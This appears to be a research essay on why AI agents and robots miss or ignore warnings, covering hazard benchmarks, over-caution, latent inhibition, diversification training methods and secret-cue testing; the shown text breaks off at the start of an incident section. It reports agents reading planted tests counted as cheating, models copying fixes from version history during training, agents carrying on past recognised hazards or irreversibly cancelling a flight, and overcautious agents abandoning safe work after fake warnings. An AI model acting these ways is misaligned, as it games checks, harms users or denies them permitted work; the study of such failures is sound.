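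Missing a gorilla in a scan does no harm because it has no medical meaning, but people also miss real hazards, even when they are looking for hazards. In an experiment described in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, people saw a road for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive on. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road.

The comparison with software agents is loose, because an agent can reread its earlier output, while a person can't look again at a scene that has passed. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists train to find certain problems that are not the reason for the scan, and some use specific search strategies for them. Engineers could still copy this practice by having a robot check each scene for known hazards separately from its route planning, though this wouldn't help with a hazard nobody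 had listed.

### Other reasons to ignore a solution

An agent that ignores a planted solution only misses out on a better score, so results from tests with planted solutions don't show how often an agent would ignore a danger. An agent may also have a good reason not to use a planted solution, since using it could be cheating.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted solutions and test files in the same kind of tasks but counted reading them as misconduct. The files were in a folder named "admin", with a note explaining what they were for. Without further instructions, five newer models read them in between 23% (Kimi K3) and 48% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of runs. When the prompt told them not to access solutions or tests, the rates fell to between 0% and 7%. A low interaction rate can therefore result from models following instructions. In one run, Claude Opus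 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to redo the task without them, which would be a sensible response to many unexpected finds.

Training may also teach agents whether to use such finds. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in training copied fixes from a project's version history and from leftover build files. The trainers reasonably removed these leaks, but doing so may also mean that models get little practice at benefiting from unexpected finds.

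These newer results don't show whether the gap Engländer and colleagues found has closed, because Roth and colleagues didn't report how often an agent saw the folder but didn't open it.

### Tests with real hazards

Agents that help with physical tasks often recognize a hazard and carry on anyway. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated kitchen scenes with hazards, such as a phone in the sink where the agent was about to wash a knife. Each model saw the scenes both as a safety judge and as the agent doing the task. Given a text description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge identified 92.5% of the hazards, but as the agent it chose the right corrective action for only 60.1%. From images alone, the figures were 52.5% and 33.1%, so poor perception accounts for part of the problem.

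When given descriptions, the smaller model Qwen 3 VL 32B identified 57% of hazards but corrected only 20%, although it chose the expected next step 81% of the time when there was no hazard. Most of its wrong actions continued the task. Passing the judge's findings to the agent raised Qwen's overall correction rate to 33%. The rate rose from 1% to 71% for misused appliances but fell from 71% to 44% for fire hazards. Nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had inserted none, so an agent that acted on every warning would get little done.

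The best models of late 2026 do better, but the gap remains. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose among six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure, or hand over to a person. An answer counted only if the model chose the right response, explained the risk and proposed a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56% on single images and 62% on image sequences. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling in 27% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the risk, compared with 20% for Claude Opus 5.5. Another model graded the answers, the images came from generated videos, and no robot carried out the proposals.

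Software agents often fail because they act in the wrong order. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. Agents that always act or always refuse score zero. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents irreversibly cancelled a flight before checking for a replacement, and only then noticed and reported that there wasn't one.

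*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between judging actions and taking them. Claude Opus 5 was right 98% of the time when it was given a fixed action and asked whether to allow, block or defer it, but it succeeded in 60% to 66% of cases, depending on the type of task, when it had to investigate and act for itself. Across the models, many failures began before any action, because agents stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the evidence. Once they had the evidence, they usually carried out single actions correctly. This suggests that engineers should block irreversible actions until the agent has made the relevant checks.

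### Warnings in documents and tool outputs

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested whether wording affects an agent's response. The agents' task was to process documents covered by a litigation hold, a legal duty to preserve them. Some versions of the task stated the hold as an explicit warning, and others gave the same facts in neutral language. The agent should have held back in both cases.

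| Model | Held back after explicit warning | Held back after neutral facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 14% |

There were only seven tasks, and only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant. The pattern also didn't hold consistently in a second set of tasks about publishing. If it does hold more widely, an agent in the warehouse may not act on a yellow patch, because the patch is a plain fact with no warning attached.

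Telling agents to be more cautious created a different problem, which was that they stopped safe work over false warnings. Xiao added a fake "compliance hold" to documents that the agent could safely process. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Flash failed to complete 10% of the tasks that it completed without the fake hold. When the prompt told it to put caution first, it failed to complete 86% of them. An ordinary performance test would have missed this change, because the model completed 96% of the tasks without fake holds under either prompt.

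Asking the agent to check warnings against official records, and labelling how trustworthy each source was, largely solved this problem. On 15 document tasks with fake warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious prompt to 100%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 33% to 73%. But Xiao supplied the trust labels, and a real system would need a secure way to produce them. A new spill also has no official record, so the robot would need another sensor or a person to check it.

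### When stopping pays

Suppose a stop costs 1 and an accident costs 50, in units such as minutes of lost work. If the probability of danger is $p$ and stopping always prevents the accident, the expected cost of driving on is $50p$. Stopping is cheaper when

$$50p>1,\qquad\text{or } p>0.02.$$

The robot should therefore stop above a 2% chance of danger. The 5% threshold in the original warehouse example would be right if an accident were only 20 times as bad as a stop.

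In the solvent example, yellow appears in 2% of scenes, with a 60% chance of danger, and the other scenes have a 0.1% chance. The average costs per scene are:

- Never stopping costs $0.013\times50\approx0.65$.
- Stopping only on yellow costs $0.02\times1+0.98\times0.001\times50\approx0.07$.
- Always stopping costs 1.

The colour-blind robot, with its estimate of 1.3% everywhere, never stops and pays 0.65.

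Stopping doesn't always prevent harm, since a robot that halts on a wet ramp may still slide. If stopping prevents only a share $q$ of accidents, the threshold becomes $1/(50q)$. With $q=0.5$, the threshold is 4%.

A robot can use this rule even when it is unsure what a signal means. Suppose it assigns probability $s$ to the idea that an unfamiliar mark signals a 60% chance of danger, and otherwise expects the usual 0.1%. The overall probability of danger is $0.6s+0.001(1-s)$, which exceeds 2% once $s$ is above about 3.2%. A small suspicion therefore justifies stopping once, because an accident is so much worse than a stop.

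### Slowing down, asking and looking again

With more options, the robot needs to stop less often. Suppose slowing down carries a loss of 0.2 and prevents 80% of accidents, so its expected loss is $0.2+10p$. Waiting for a person to look at the image carries a loss of 0.3. If the person recognizes 90% of dangers, the robot stops for those, with a loss of 1, and the missed 10% lead to accidents, with a loss of 50. The expected loss from asking is $0.3+0.9p+0.1p\times50=0.3+5.9p$, assuming the person never mistakes a safe scene for a dangerous one. These losses are invented, and the option with the lowest expected loss in each column is in bold.

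| Action | 0.1% danger | 1.3% danger | 5% danger | 60% danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | **0.05** | 0.65 | 2.50 | 30.00 |
| Slow down | 0.21 | **0.33** | 0.70 | 6.20 |
| Ask a person | 0.31 | 0.38 | **0.60** | 3.84 |
| Stop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |

The robot should slow down above a 0.5% chance of danger, ask above about 2.4%, and stop above about 12%. Slowing down everywhere cuts even the colour-blind robot's loss from 0.65 to 0.33, but that is still almost five times the loss for a robot that stops only where it detects yellow.

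Asking is worthwhile only if the person is reliable. If tired reviewers miss 40% of dangers, the expected loss from asking is $0.3+20.6p$, which is never lower than the expected loss from slowing down.

The robot could also check for itself whether the patch is wet, for example by shining a light on it. Suppose this check costs 0.1, detects 90% of spills and wrongly flags 10% of dry patches. At a 5% chance of danger, the check comes back positive 14% of the time, and the robot then stops. Otherwise it drives on, and the 0.5% chance of a missed spill adds an average cost of $0.005\times50=0.25$. The total is $0.1+0.14+0.25=0.49$, less than any option in the table.

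At a 60% chance of danger, the same check wouldn't help the robot decide what to do. Even a negative result would leave a 14% chance of danger, and the robot would stop anyway. Evidence is worth gathering for the current decision only if it could change that decision, although it might also help the robot learn what the signal means. The check must also be safe, so the robot shouldn't drive onto the patch to see whether its wheels slip.

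### How predators treat unfamiliar colours

Animals face a similar choice when they meet unfamiliar prey, since they may miss a meal if they avoid it or be poisoned if they eat it. Biologists distinguish *neophobia*, an initial avoidance of new prey, from *dietary conservatism*, a longer reluctance to add it to the diet. According to *Lack of neophobic responses to color in a jumping spider*, birds often avoid food in new colours, sometimes more strongly if it is red or yellow. The jumping spiders in that study use colour to choose prey but showed no such caution.

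In *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?*, Thompson and Portugal (2025) put out pastry caterpillars for wild birds at a site in the UK, some green and some black and yellow. At first both kinds were edible, and attacks on them increased steadily, with neither colour giving any protection. After the researchers made the black-and-yellow ones bitter, predators attacked those less than the green ones. The birds seem to have learned from the taste, although Thompson and Portugal also discuss other explanations.

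*Avoidance of an aposematically coloured butterfly by wild birds* (Dell'Aglio, Stevens and Jiggins, 2016) describes a tropical forest experiment with bad-tasting model butterflies whose pattern was unknown to local birds. Attacks fell significantly between the first trial and the second, which suggests that the birds learned to avoid the models.

Other animals are wary from the start. Geckos hesitated to attack unfamiliar prey in *Fear of the new?*, and *Diversity in warning coloration* describes two bird species, motmots and kiskadees, that avoid coral snake patterns without any experience of the snakes. Coral snakes are highly venomous, so a bird may not survive to learn from a mistake. Under the stopping rule, too, a more harmful accident justifies stopping at a lower chance of danger. If the loss from an accident were 5,000 instead of 50, stopping would be worthwhile at any chance above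 0.02%.

The animal evidence therefore fits strong built-in avoidance of a few very dangerous signs, with milder caution towards other new things, better than it fits equal wariness of everything new. Engineers could build something similar into a robot, but only for hazards they already know about, whereas avoidance of deadly patterns in animals has evolved over many generations.

### An agent that stops too often

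An agent can be too wary to be useful, and current models already tend to be too cautious. In tests by Cui and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly went ahead in only 3% to 5% of cases that called for a refusal, a question, precautions or human help. But it did not simply proceed in 42% to 49% of the cases where doing so was safe.

Safety training can make this worse. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 40,000 safety examples. Its overall score improved, but it handed over to a person in 56% of the cases where it could have recovered by itself, up from 7%. In *IS-Bench* (2025), a test of household tasks, reminding agents to think about safety made them safer but reduced task success by 9.4%.

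The objection is correct for a robot that stops at everything new. On the busy day in the previous section's example, the robots encountered 2,000 harmless new sights and five new hazards. Stopping at all of them would bring a total penalty of 2,005, while driving through all five hazards would bring at most 250. The chance that any one new sight is dangerous is only about 0.25%, so even slowing down wouldn't be worthwhile.

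The calculation changes if the robots stop only for the first example of each new kind. Suppose the 2,000 harmless sights come from 80 causes, each counted as one kind, and each of the five hazards is a separate kind. The robots would then stop 85 times, at a total cost of 85, and avoid accidents that would cost 250. This approach requires a reliable check at each stop and a way for the robots to share the results. It fails if the system groups a hazard with something harmless that a person has already approved.

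Engineers adjusting a rule for when an agent should stop should count unnecessary stops as well as missed dangers. Liu and colleagues' paired tasks account for both, because an agent gets credit for holding back only if it also acts when it should.

This wariness doesn't help with the yellow patch, because the patch isn't new. Before the solvent arrived, yellow patches were no more dangerous than the rest of the floor. Stopping at all 200 patches a day would have incurred a penalty of 200 to avoid accidents with a total penalty of about 10, so the robot was right to keep driving. But long harmless experience can make a later change harder to learn. In animals, this effect is called latent inhibition.

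## Learning what a new signal means

Latent inhibition became widely known through a 1959 experiment by Lubow and Moore with sheep and goats. The animals encountered a stimulus ten times with no consequence, then had to learn to bend a leg in response to it. *Human latent inhibition* (Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy, 2018) reports that the animals needed 26 trials to reach the required standard, compared with 19 for a stimulus they had never encountered.

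The delay can be much longer. *Latent Inhibition* (Weiss and Brown, 1974) describes an earlier experiment in which children heard a tone followed by a command to raise a hand. Most children began raising a hand at the tone alone after two or three trials, but those who had already heard the tone without the command needed more than 60.

By 1974, researchers had also found the effect in rats, rabbits, cats, mice and human adults, and later in honey bees. More exposures generally produce a longer delay. Rabbits that had heard a tone of one pitch were slowest to learn about that pitch, and learned faster the further the new tone was from it. The delay was also smaller when animals had met the stimulus outside the training chamber.

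Exposure doesn't always slow learning. Five exposures had no effect in one study of students, and 280 had none in a study of rabbits, where the task was so hard that every animal needed over 500 trials. Of the 59 studies in people that Byrom and colleagues reviewed, 52 found some slowing, but none had the controls to show that exposure alone caused it. Many, for example, gave people a distracting task during the exposures.

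### Inattention or interference

One explanation is that animals stop paying attention to a stimulus that predicts nothing, so they form new associations with it slowly. Another is that they learn the new meaning at normal speed, but their memory that nothing followed the stimulus interferes when they have to respond. In some experiments, a change of place between exposure and training weakened the effect, which is evidence for interference.

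Two findings count against the idea that the animals simply learn that the stimulus means safety. In an experiment by Rescorla, which Weiss and Brown discuss, rats that had already heard a tone were slow to learn that it predicted a shock, but also slow to learn that it predicted the absence of one. A safety signal should also reduce fear of other stimuli, and *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure* notes that most studies have failed to find this.

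Inattention doesn't explain everything either. Bonardi, Brilot and Jennings (2016), in *Learning About the CS During Latent Inhibition*, trained rats to expect food after a sound. The rats responded less to a familiar sound than to a new one, but they timed the food's arrival better with the familiar sound, so they can't have ignored it completely. *Inhibitory Properties of a Latent Inhibitor After Preexposure* supports a combined account by Hall and Rodríguez, in which the stimulus becomes harder to learn about and the animal also learns that nothing follows it. Byrom and colleagues see no consensus and suspect that different experiments measure different mechanisms.

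### A few learning trials

The Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of conditioning from 1972, doesn't predict latent inhibition. It describes how the strength $V$ of the link between a cue and an outcome changes on each trial:

$$\Delta V=\alpha\beta\,\big(\lambda-\textstyle\sum V\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is how noticeable the cue is, $\beta$ is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and $\sum V$ is the total strength of all cues present. The target $\lambda$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. When an animal meets a new cue and nothing follows, both $\lambda$ and $V$ are 0, so $V$ doesn't change. The model also holds $\alpha$ constant, so after a thousand harmless exposures the cue has the same $\alpha$ and $V$ as it did before the first.

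In attention accounts, $\alpha$ falls during the exposures. Suppose $\alpha\beta$ is 0.3 for a new cue and has dropped to 0.1 for a familiar one, and the outcome now always follows either cue.

| Trial | Strength, new cue | Strength, familiar cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

If the animal responds once the strength passes 0.5, it needs two trials with the new cue and seven with the familiar one. A robot learning about spills could have an accident on each extra trial.

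### Whether networks show the same delay

A simple classifier learns by almost the same rule as the Rescorla–Wagner model. Suppose the robot's representation records yellow as a number $a$, and records 0 when there is no yellow. The engineers add a danger classifier that multiplies this number by a weight $w$, which starts at 0. If they train it on a spill by gradient descent with a squared error, the danger estimate $wa$ changes by

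$$\Delta(wa)=\eta\,a^2\,(1-wa),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Nothing in this formula depends on how many harmless patches the robot has passed. A history of irrelevance slows learning only if it has made $a$ smaller.

Training for invariance could slow later learning by shrinking $a$. With $\eta=0.3$ and $a=1$, the estimate passes 0.5 after two steps. If training has shrunk $a$ to a third, the classifier learns at a ninth of the speed and needs 21 steps. At $a=0$ it never learns. Hermann and Lampinen found that training weakened the features a task didn't need, which suggests that this shrinking happens in practice, although they measured how readable the features were and not how quickly a network could relearn them.

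The comparison with animals fails if training has removed the cue altogether. Bonardi's rats could still hear the familiar sound and had learned something about it, but a colour-blind network has nothing left to relearn from. If a delay comes only from a small $a$, engineers can remove it by scaling $a$ up or by training many times on the same stored spills, which requires no new accidents. Scaling also magnifies noise, so it doesn't help if noise already hides the signal.

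After long training on a series of tasks, a network may also get worse at learning new ones, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Unlike latent inhibition, which affects a particular cue, loss of plasticity affects learning about any cue, including the violet foam the robot has never seen.

A version of Lubow and Moore's experiment could distinguish difficulty learning one cue from a general loss of plasticity. Engineers would train one network on images with randomly recoloured floors and another on the same images without any yellow, then give both the same labelled spills and count how many each needs to learn the cue. If the recoloured network is slower than the other only with yellow, its training has made that cue harder to learn. If both are slower than a fresh network with every cue, they have lost plasticity. Without such a test, any estimate of how much invariance training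 slows relearning is a guess.

### When old data outvote new data

A robot can also learn slowly because its engineers train it on all their data at once. Byrom and colleagues mention a similar explanation for slow learning in animals, which may average over both phases of the experiment. If an outcome always follows a cue in the second phase, but the animal has already met the cue 80 times without it, averaging can lower the contingency from 1 to 0.2.

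The warehouse robots pass 200 yellow patches a day, so after 180 harmless days the log contains 36,000 of them. Once the solvent arrives, 120 of the 200 patches each day are dangerous. At the end of the first day, the share of dangerous patches in the whole log is $120/36{,}200\approx0.3\%$. It passes 2%, the level at which stopping is worthwhile, on the seventh day, after about 745 dangerous patches.

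An agent that allows for a change of meaning can learn from a single spill. Suppose it starts with a 1 in 10,000 suspicion that yellow now signals a 60% chance of danger instead of 0.1%. A spill on a yellow patch is 600 times as likely if the suspicion is right, so the odds rise from about 0.0001 to 0.06, a probability of 5.7%. The estimated danger of the next yellow patch is then

$$0.057\times0.6+0.943\times0.001\approx3.5\%,$$

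which is enough to stop. If that patch turns out to be harmless, the estimate falls to 1.5% and the robot drives on again. Two spills in a row would raise it to 58%.

This calculation assumes that the agent already suspects yellow is the warning signal. In practice, the first spill may also be glossy, lie near a drum and have appeared after a delivery, and any of these features could be the signal instead.

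### Two rules and a few labels

Suppose every spill in the first reports is both yellow and glossy, and every safe floor is neither. The rules "yellow is dangerous" and "gloss is dangerous" fit these labels equally well. With ordinary training, a network usually learns whichever rule is easier, and several networks trained independently tend to learn the same one.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method called DivDis that learns different rules and then chooses between them. It trains one network with several output heads. Each head has to give the right answer on the labelled images, but the heads' answers on a separate set of unlabelled images should be statistically independent. With $f_i$ for head $i$ and $\hat y_i$ for its answer, training minimizes

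$$\sum_i \mathcal L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary error. The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images. The third keeps each head's mix of predictions close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that a head can't become independent by predicting "safe" for every floor.

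Making the heads' answers independent works better here than making them always disagree, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to a yellow detector still depends entirely on yellow. If the unlabelled images contain equal numbers of floors that are yellow and glossy, only yellow, only glossy, and neither, a yellow head and a gloss head agree on exactly half of them. One head's answer then gives no information about the other's.

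The method then finds the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. A wet grey floor labelled safe would count against the gloss rule. The system keeps the head that gets most of these labels right.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a harder version of Waterbirds, in which every labelled bird stood on its usual background, so background and bird were equally good clues in training. The unlabelled images contained all combinations. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4% with DivDis, compared with 34.8% with two independently trained networks. In tests that varied the number of labels, DivDis did better with four labelled images than two alternatives did with 128. One of those alternatives retrained only the network's last layer.

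### What the unlabelled images have to contain

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, which trains whole networks one after another. The second network has to fit the labelled data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of danger that the two networks give for an image, the penalty is

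$$-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big].$$

If both say 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second says 0.1 instead, it falls to 0.20.

One test of D-BAT used a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits, each always shown in its own colour during training. When the test digits had random colours, ordinary training scored 12.3%, close to guessing, while the better of the two D-BAT networks scored 90.2%. D-BAT's results depended on what the unlabelled images showed. In another test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a car or truck. D-BAT scored 73.3% when the unlabelled pictures also showed cars and trucks, but 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs. Ordinary training scored 50% in both cases.

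*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found this dependence in both methods. DivDis works best when the competing clues are unrelated in the unlabelled images, and D-BAT when they always point in opposite directions. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when these conditions weren't met. Using the second-best network design or pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement. These tests assumed that someone could always pick the best rule afterwards, so they tend to overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice.

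Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some rule is correct on both the labelled data and the new data, but "yellow is dangerous" is wrong about all 36,000 old patches. Training on the full log would therefore reject the rule that is now correct. The engineers would have to use labels from after the solvent arrived, or give the network the date or the delivery records as input.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca et al., 2025) addresses the shortage of suitable images by using an image generator to produce new combinations of features. It reports results on par with methods that collect extra data. A generator could supply pictures of matt yellow floors, but a person or a sensor would still have to find out which real floors are slippery.

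### Concept extrapolation

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general version of this problem. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went together with all the other signs of death. Heart surgery made it possible for a heart to stop without the other signs, so the definition had to change. Franklin and colleagues call such a separation *model splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. For the robot, "safe floor" used to mean a floor without obstacles, and now it has to mean a floor without obstacles or chemicals.

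Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, turn the idea into a training method, ACE, on which they have a patent pending. Engineers set a minimum share of unlabelled images on which the two heads should disagree, rather than requiring independence or complete disagreement. With 1,000 images and a minimum of 10%, ACE finds the 50 images most likely to get "danger" from the first head and "safe" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those images and leaves them free to agree on the rest.

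The comparison below uses the ordinary version of Waterbirds, with labels only for the birds.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's lead over DivDis on the worst combination is smaller than the variation between runs. It has a clearer advantage in recognizing the background, which nobody had labelled. A system that learns both rules this well could keep the one it doesn't need now in case it matters later.

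The minimum has to be realistic, because ACE did poorly when the rules differed on fewer images than specified. In the warehouse, only 2% of scenes contain yellow, so a minimum of even 10% would probably be too high for a random sample. The engineers could first select scenes that contain yellow or gloss. Daniels and colleagues also warn that heads can learn to disagree about something unrelated, such as the lighting, while still fitting the labels.

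### Which scenes to label first

A common way to save on labelling is to have people label the inputs on which the model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works badly when the model relies on a misleading cue. A classifier that recognizes birds by their background is confident but wrong about a waterbird on land, so the method seldom selects such images for labelling. Similarly, it would not select yellow floors if a robot had learned that they are safe.

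Their remedy uses records of where each image came from, such as the camera or the hospital. It averages the model's uncertainty over each source and requests labels from the most uncertain one. On a version of Colored MNIST with four sources, one of which reversed the link between colour and label, this method needed 67 labels to reach 60% accuracy on the worst group. Choosing the most uncertain individual images took 350, and sampling all sources equally took 257. On real tissue images from five hospitals, the method needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy at the worst hospital, while choosing the most uncertain individual images took 370.

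The advantage shrank when each source contained both kinds of image. A new danger in a warehouse may well begin in one aisle or with one delivery. That would suit the method, but only if the log records the aisle and the delivery.

### From the first spill to a retrained robot

Nobody has tested the following order of work as a whole. It is an inference from the results above.

1. Log the raw images from the start, with the time, place, camera and recent deliveries.

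2. Label the first incidents as soon as workers report them, and close the affected aisles in the meantime. The engineers should also label scenes that separate the possible explanations, such as matt yellow patches and glossy grey floors. Ten more images of glossy yellow spills would add little. They should keep labels from before and after the change apart.

3. Check whether the representation still contains the cue, using the yellow-tape probe. The engineers don't have to wait for more incidents, because the probe only has to detect the colour and not its meaning.

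4. If the probe succeeds, train a new danger head on the existing representation. If several rules still fit, train two heads that disagree and label the scenes that divide them.

5. If the probe fails even after a search with stronger probes, train a separate spill network from the raw images, or retrain the encoder without recolouring the floors. Retraining the encoder changes the input to the route planner, which may then start to follow floor colour again.

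## Testing the whole system and reading incident records

After retraining the robot, the engineers can check that it stops for yellow spills, but they already know about that danger. To estimate how it would handle a new one, they need to test it with warnings they did not use in building it. They can also study incidents involving real systems, although few records show why a system missed a warning.

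### A test with secret cues

None of the published tests described below includes every part of the following design, which is inferred from how systems miss warnings.

An evaluator from outside the engineering team lists possible cues and sorts them into families, such as floor colours, sounds, shapes, and gestures by workers. A random draw determines which families the engineers may use, and the evaluator keeps the others secret until the test. Withholding only single cues would make the test too easy, because a robot trained on orange, red and blue spills may well stop for a yellow one and still ignore the hiss of a leaking valve.

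Pretrained models complicate this, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen most real warning signs. The evaluator can avoid this problem by giving an arbitrary cue an arbitrary meaning. For example, a checkered floor covering could be harmless throughout training and slippery only in the test. It should stay harmless in half of the test runs, because otherwise a robot that stops at everything would get a perfect score.

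Because the pattern doesn't change, the evaluator has to provide other evidence of danger, such as a skid or a worker's radio call, and count how many more encounters pass before the robot changes its behavior. With a new sight, such as the violet foam, the evaluator can test the robot's response on the first encounter.

For each cue, the evaluator fits a probe to test whether the representation contains it, checks the log for an alarm, and notes whether the robot slowed down, stopped or asked for help. Suppose there are 30 cues. The representation contains 27 of them, the detector flags 12 of those, and the robot acts on 9 of the 12. Of the 21 misses, 3 are removed signals, 15 are unused and 3 are not acted on. A better detector could help with up to 15 cues, while a better decision rule could help with only 3. The engineers could not have worked out which to improve from the overall score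 of 9 out of 30.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose instead that the robot acts on all 30 cues. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ independent cues without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 30 cues this is 9.5%, so a robot with a perfect score could still miss almost one warning in ten.

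| Independent cues | Misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The limit for five cues can also apply to a test with 30 cues. If the 30 cues come from five families, and the robot handles either every cue in a family or none, the test provides only five independent checks. Repeating each cue a hundred times doesn't add more checks, because it only measures more precisely how the robot handles that cue.

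A company could also pass by repeating the test enough times. A robot that misses 10% of cues has a 4% chance of a perfect score on a test of 30. If the company tests ten equally poor versions, each with fresh cues, there is a 35% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The evaluator should therefore report every attempt.

All these limits hold only for cues like those in the sample. A test that uses floor colours doesn't measure the miss rate for sounds, and any list of dangers that people write will leave out the ones nobody thought of. Incident reports from other industries could broaden the list, but it would still be incomplete.

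### Monopoly with changed rules

The closest published tests come from SAIL-ON, a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), its aim is to create AI systems that act appropriately in novel situations, including those that violate an assumption in the agent's model of the world. The yellow patch would qualify, because the robot's model includes the assumption that floor colour doesn't matter.

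Some of the tests use the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a library of about 45 to 50 changes to the game, which the organizers keep secret from the competing teams. They occasionally release a few changes they have already used, so that the teams can improve, and test the agents on the rest.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results for one agent, which an independent evaluator tested in trials of 100 games against three standard opponents. In each trial, the evaluator introduced a change during one of the games and kept it for the rest of the trial. The evaluator scored detection and wins separately. The table shows results for the hardest version of each type of change, along with the best score any rival team achieved on each measure.

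| Change | Detection, agent | Detection, best rival | Games won, agent | Games won, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

With hard class changes, the agent's detection score was twice that of the best rival, but it won fewer games. With hard representation changes, it usually failed to detect the change but still won more often than in the ordinary game. So detecting a change didn't guarantee a good response, and the agent could sometimes cope with a change it hadn't detected. The win rates are only roughly comparable across rows, because a change can make the game easier or harder.

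A scoring scheme can hide this difference. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives an agent one point for completing its mission and half a point if it detects the novelty but understands it only well enough to abort. The scheme's table pairs every failed mission with an undetected novelty, so it has no category for an agent that detects the novelty and fails anyway. However, the paper also plans separate measures of detection and reaction.

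Unlike most benchmarks, these tests withhold the changes properly. But their descriptions don't mention training an agent to ignore a feature before making it dangerous, or probing the agent's representation. The solutions planted by Engländer and colleagues also separate noticing from acting, but they involve no danger.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Experiments on it are closer to the warehouse problem in one respect, because they test what an agent learned to disregard.

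The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end of the level during training, so heading for the coin and heading for the right end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent could still avoid the obstacles but often missed the coin and ran to the end.

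The failure became rarer as the researchers placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a little variation was enough. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also collected coins everywhere else. The researchers knew which feature to vary, but the warehouse engineers had no reason to vary the danger of yellow floors.

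*CoinRun* (2023) reports that ACE, the concept-extrapolation method that trains rules to disagree, also led its agent to the right goal. The agent kept learning in the changed levels, without information about the rewards there. This is closer to a deployed robot's situation, although the robot would have to survive its first encounters to learn from them.

In these experiments the agent misses a reward rather than a danger, and we can't tell from its score whether its network still represented the coin. A closer test could vary the colour of the walls at random during training and make blue walls deadly only in the test. Researchers could then count how many levels a learning agent loses before it avoids blue, and probe its network for the colour. Robotics benchmarks such as *HazardArena* test dangerous scenes, but with hazards that people already recognize.

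### The Tempe crash

Real incidents could show whether learned invariances cause harm outside the laboratory. An incident counts as an example only if the record shows that training made the system insensitive to the warning signal. None of the cases below meets that standard, but they show other ways systems fail to respond to warnings.

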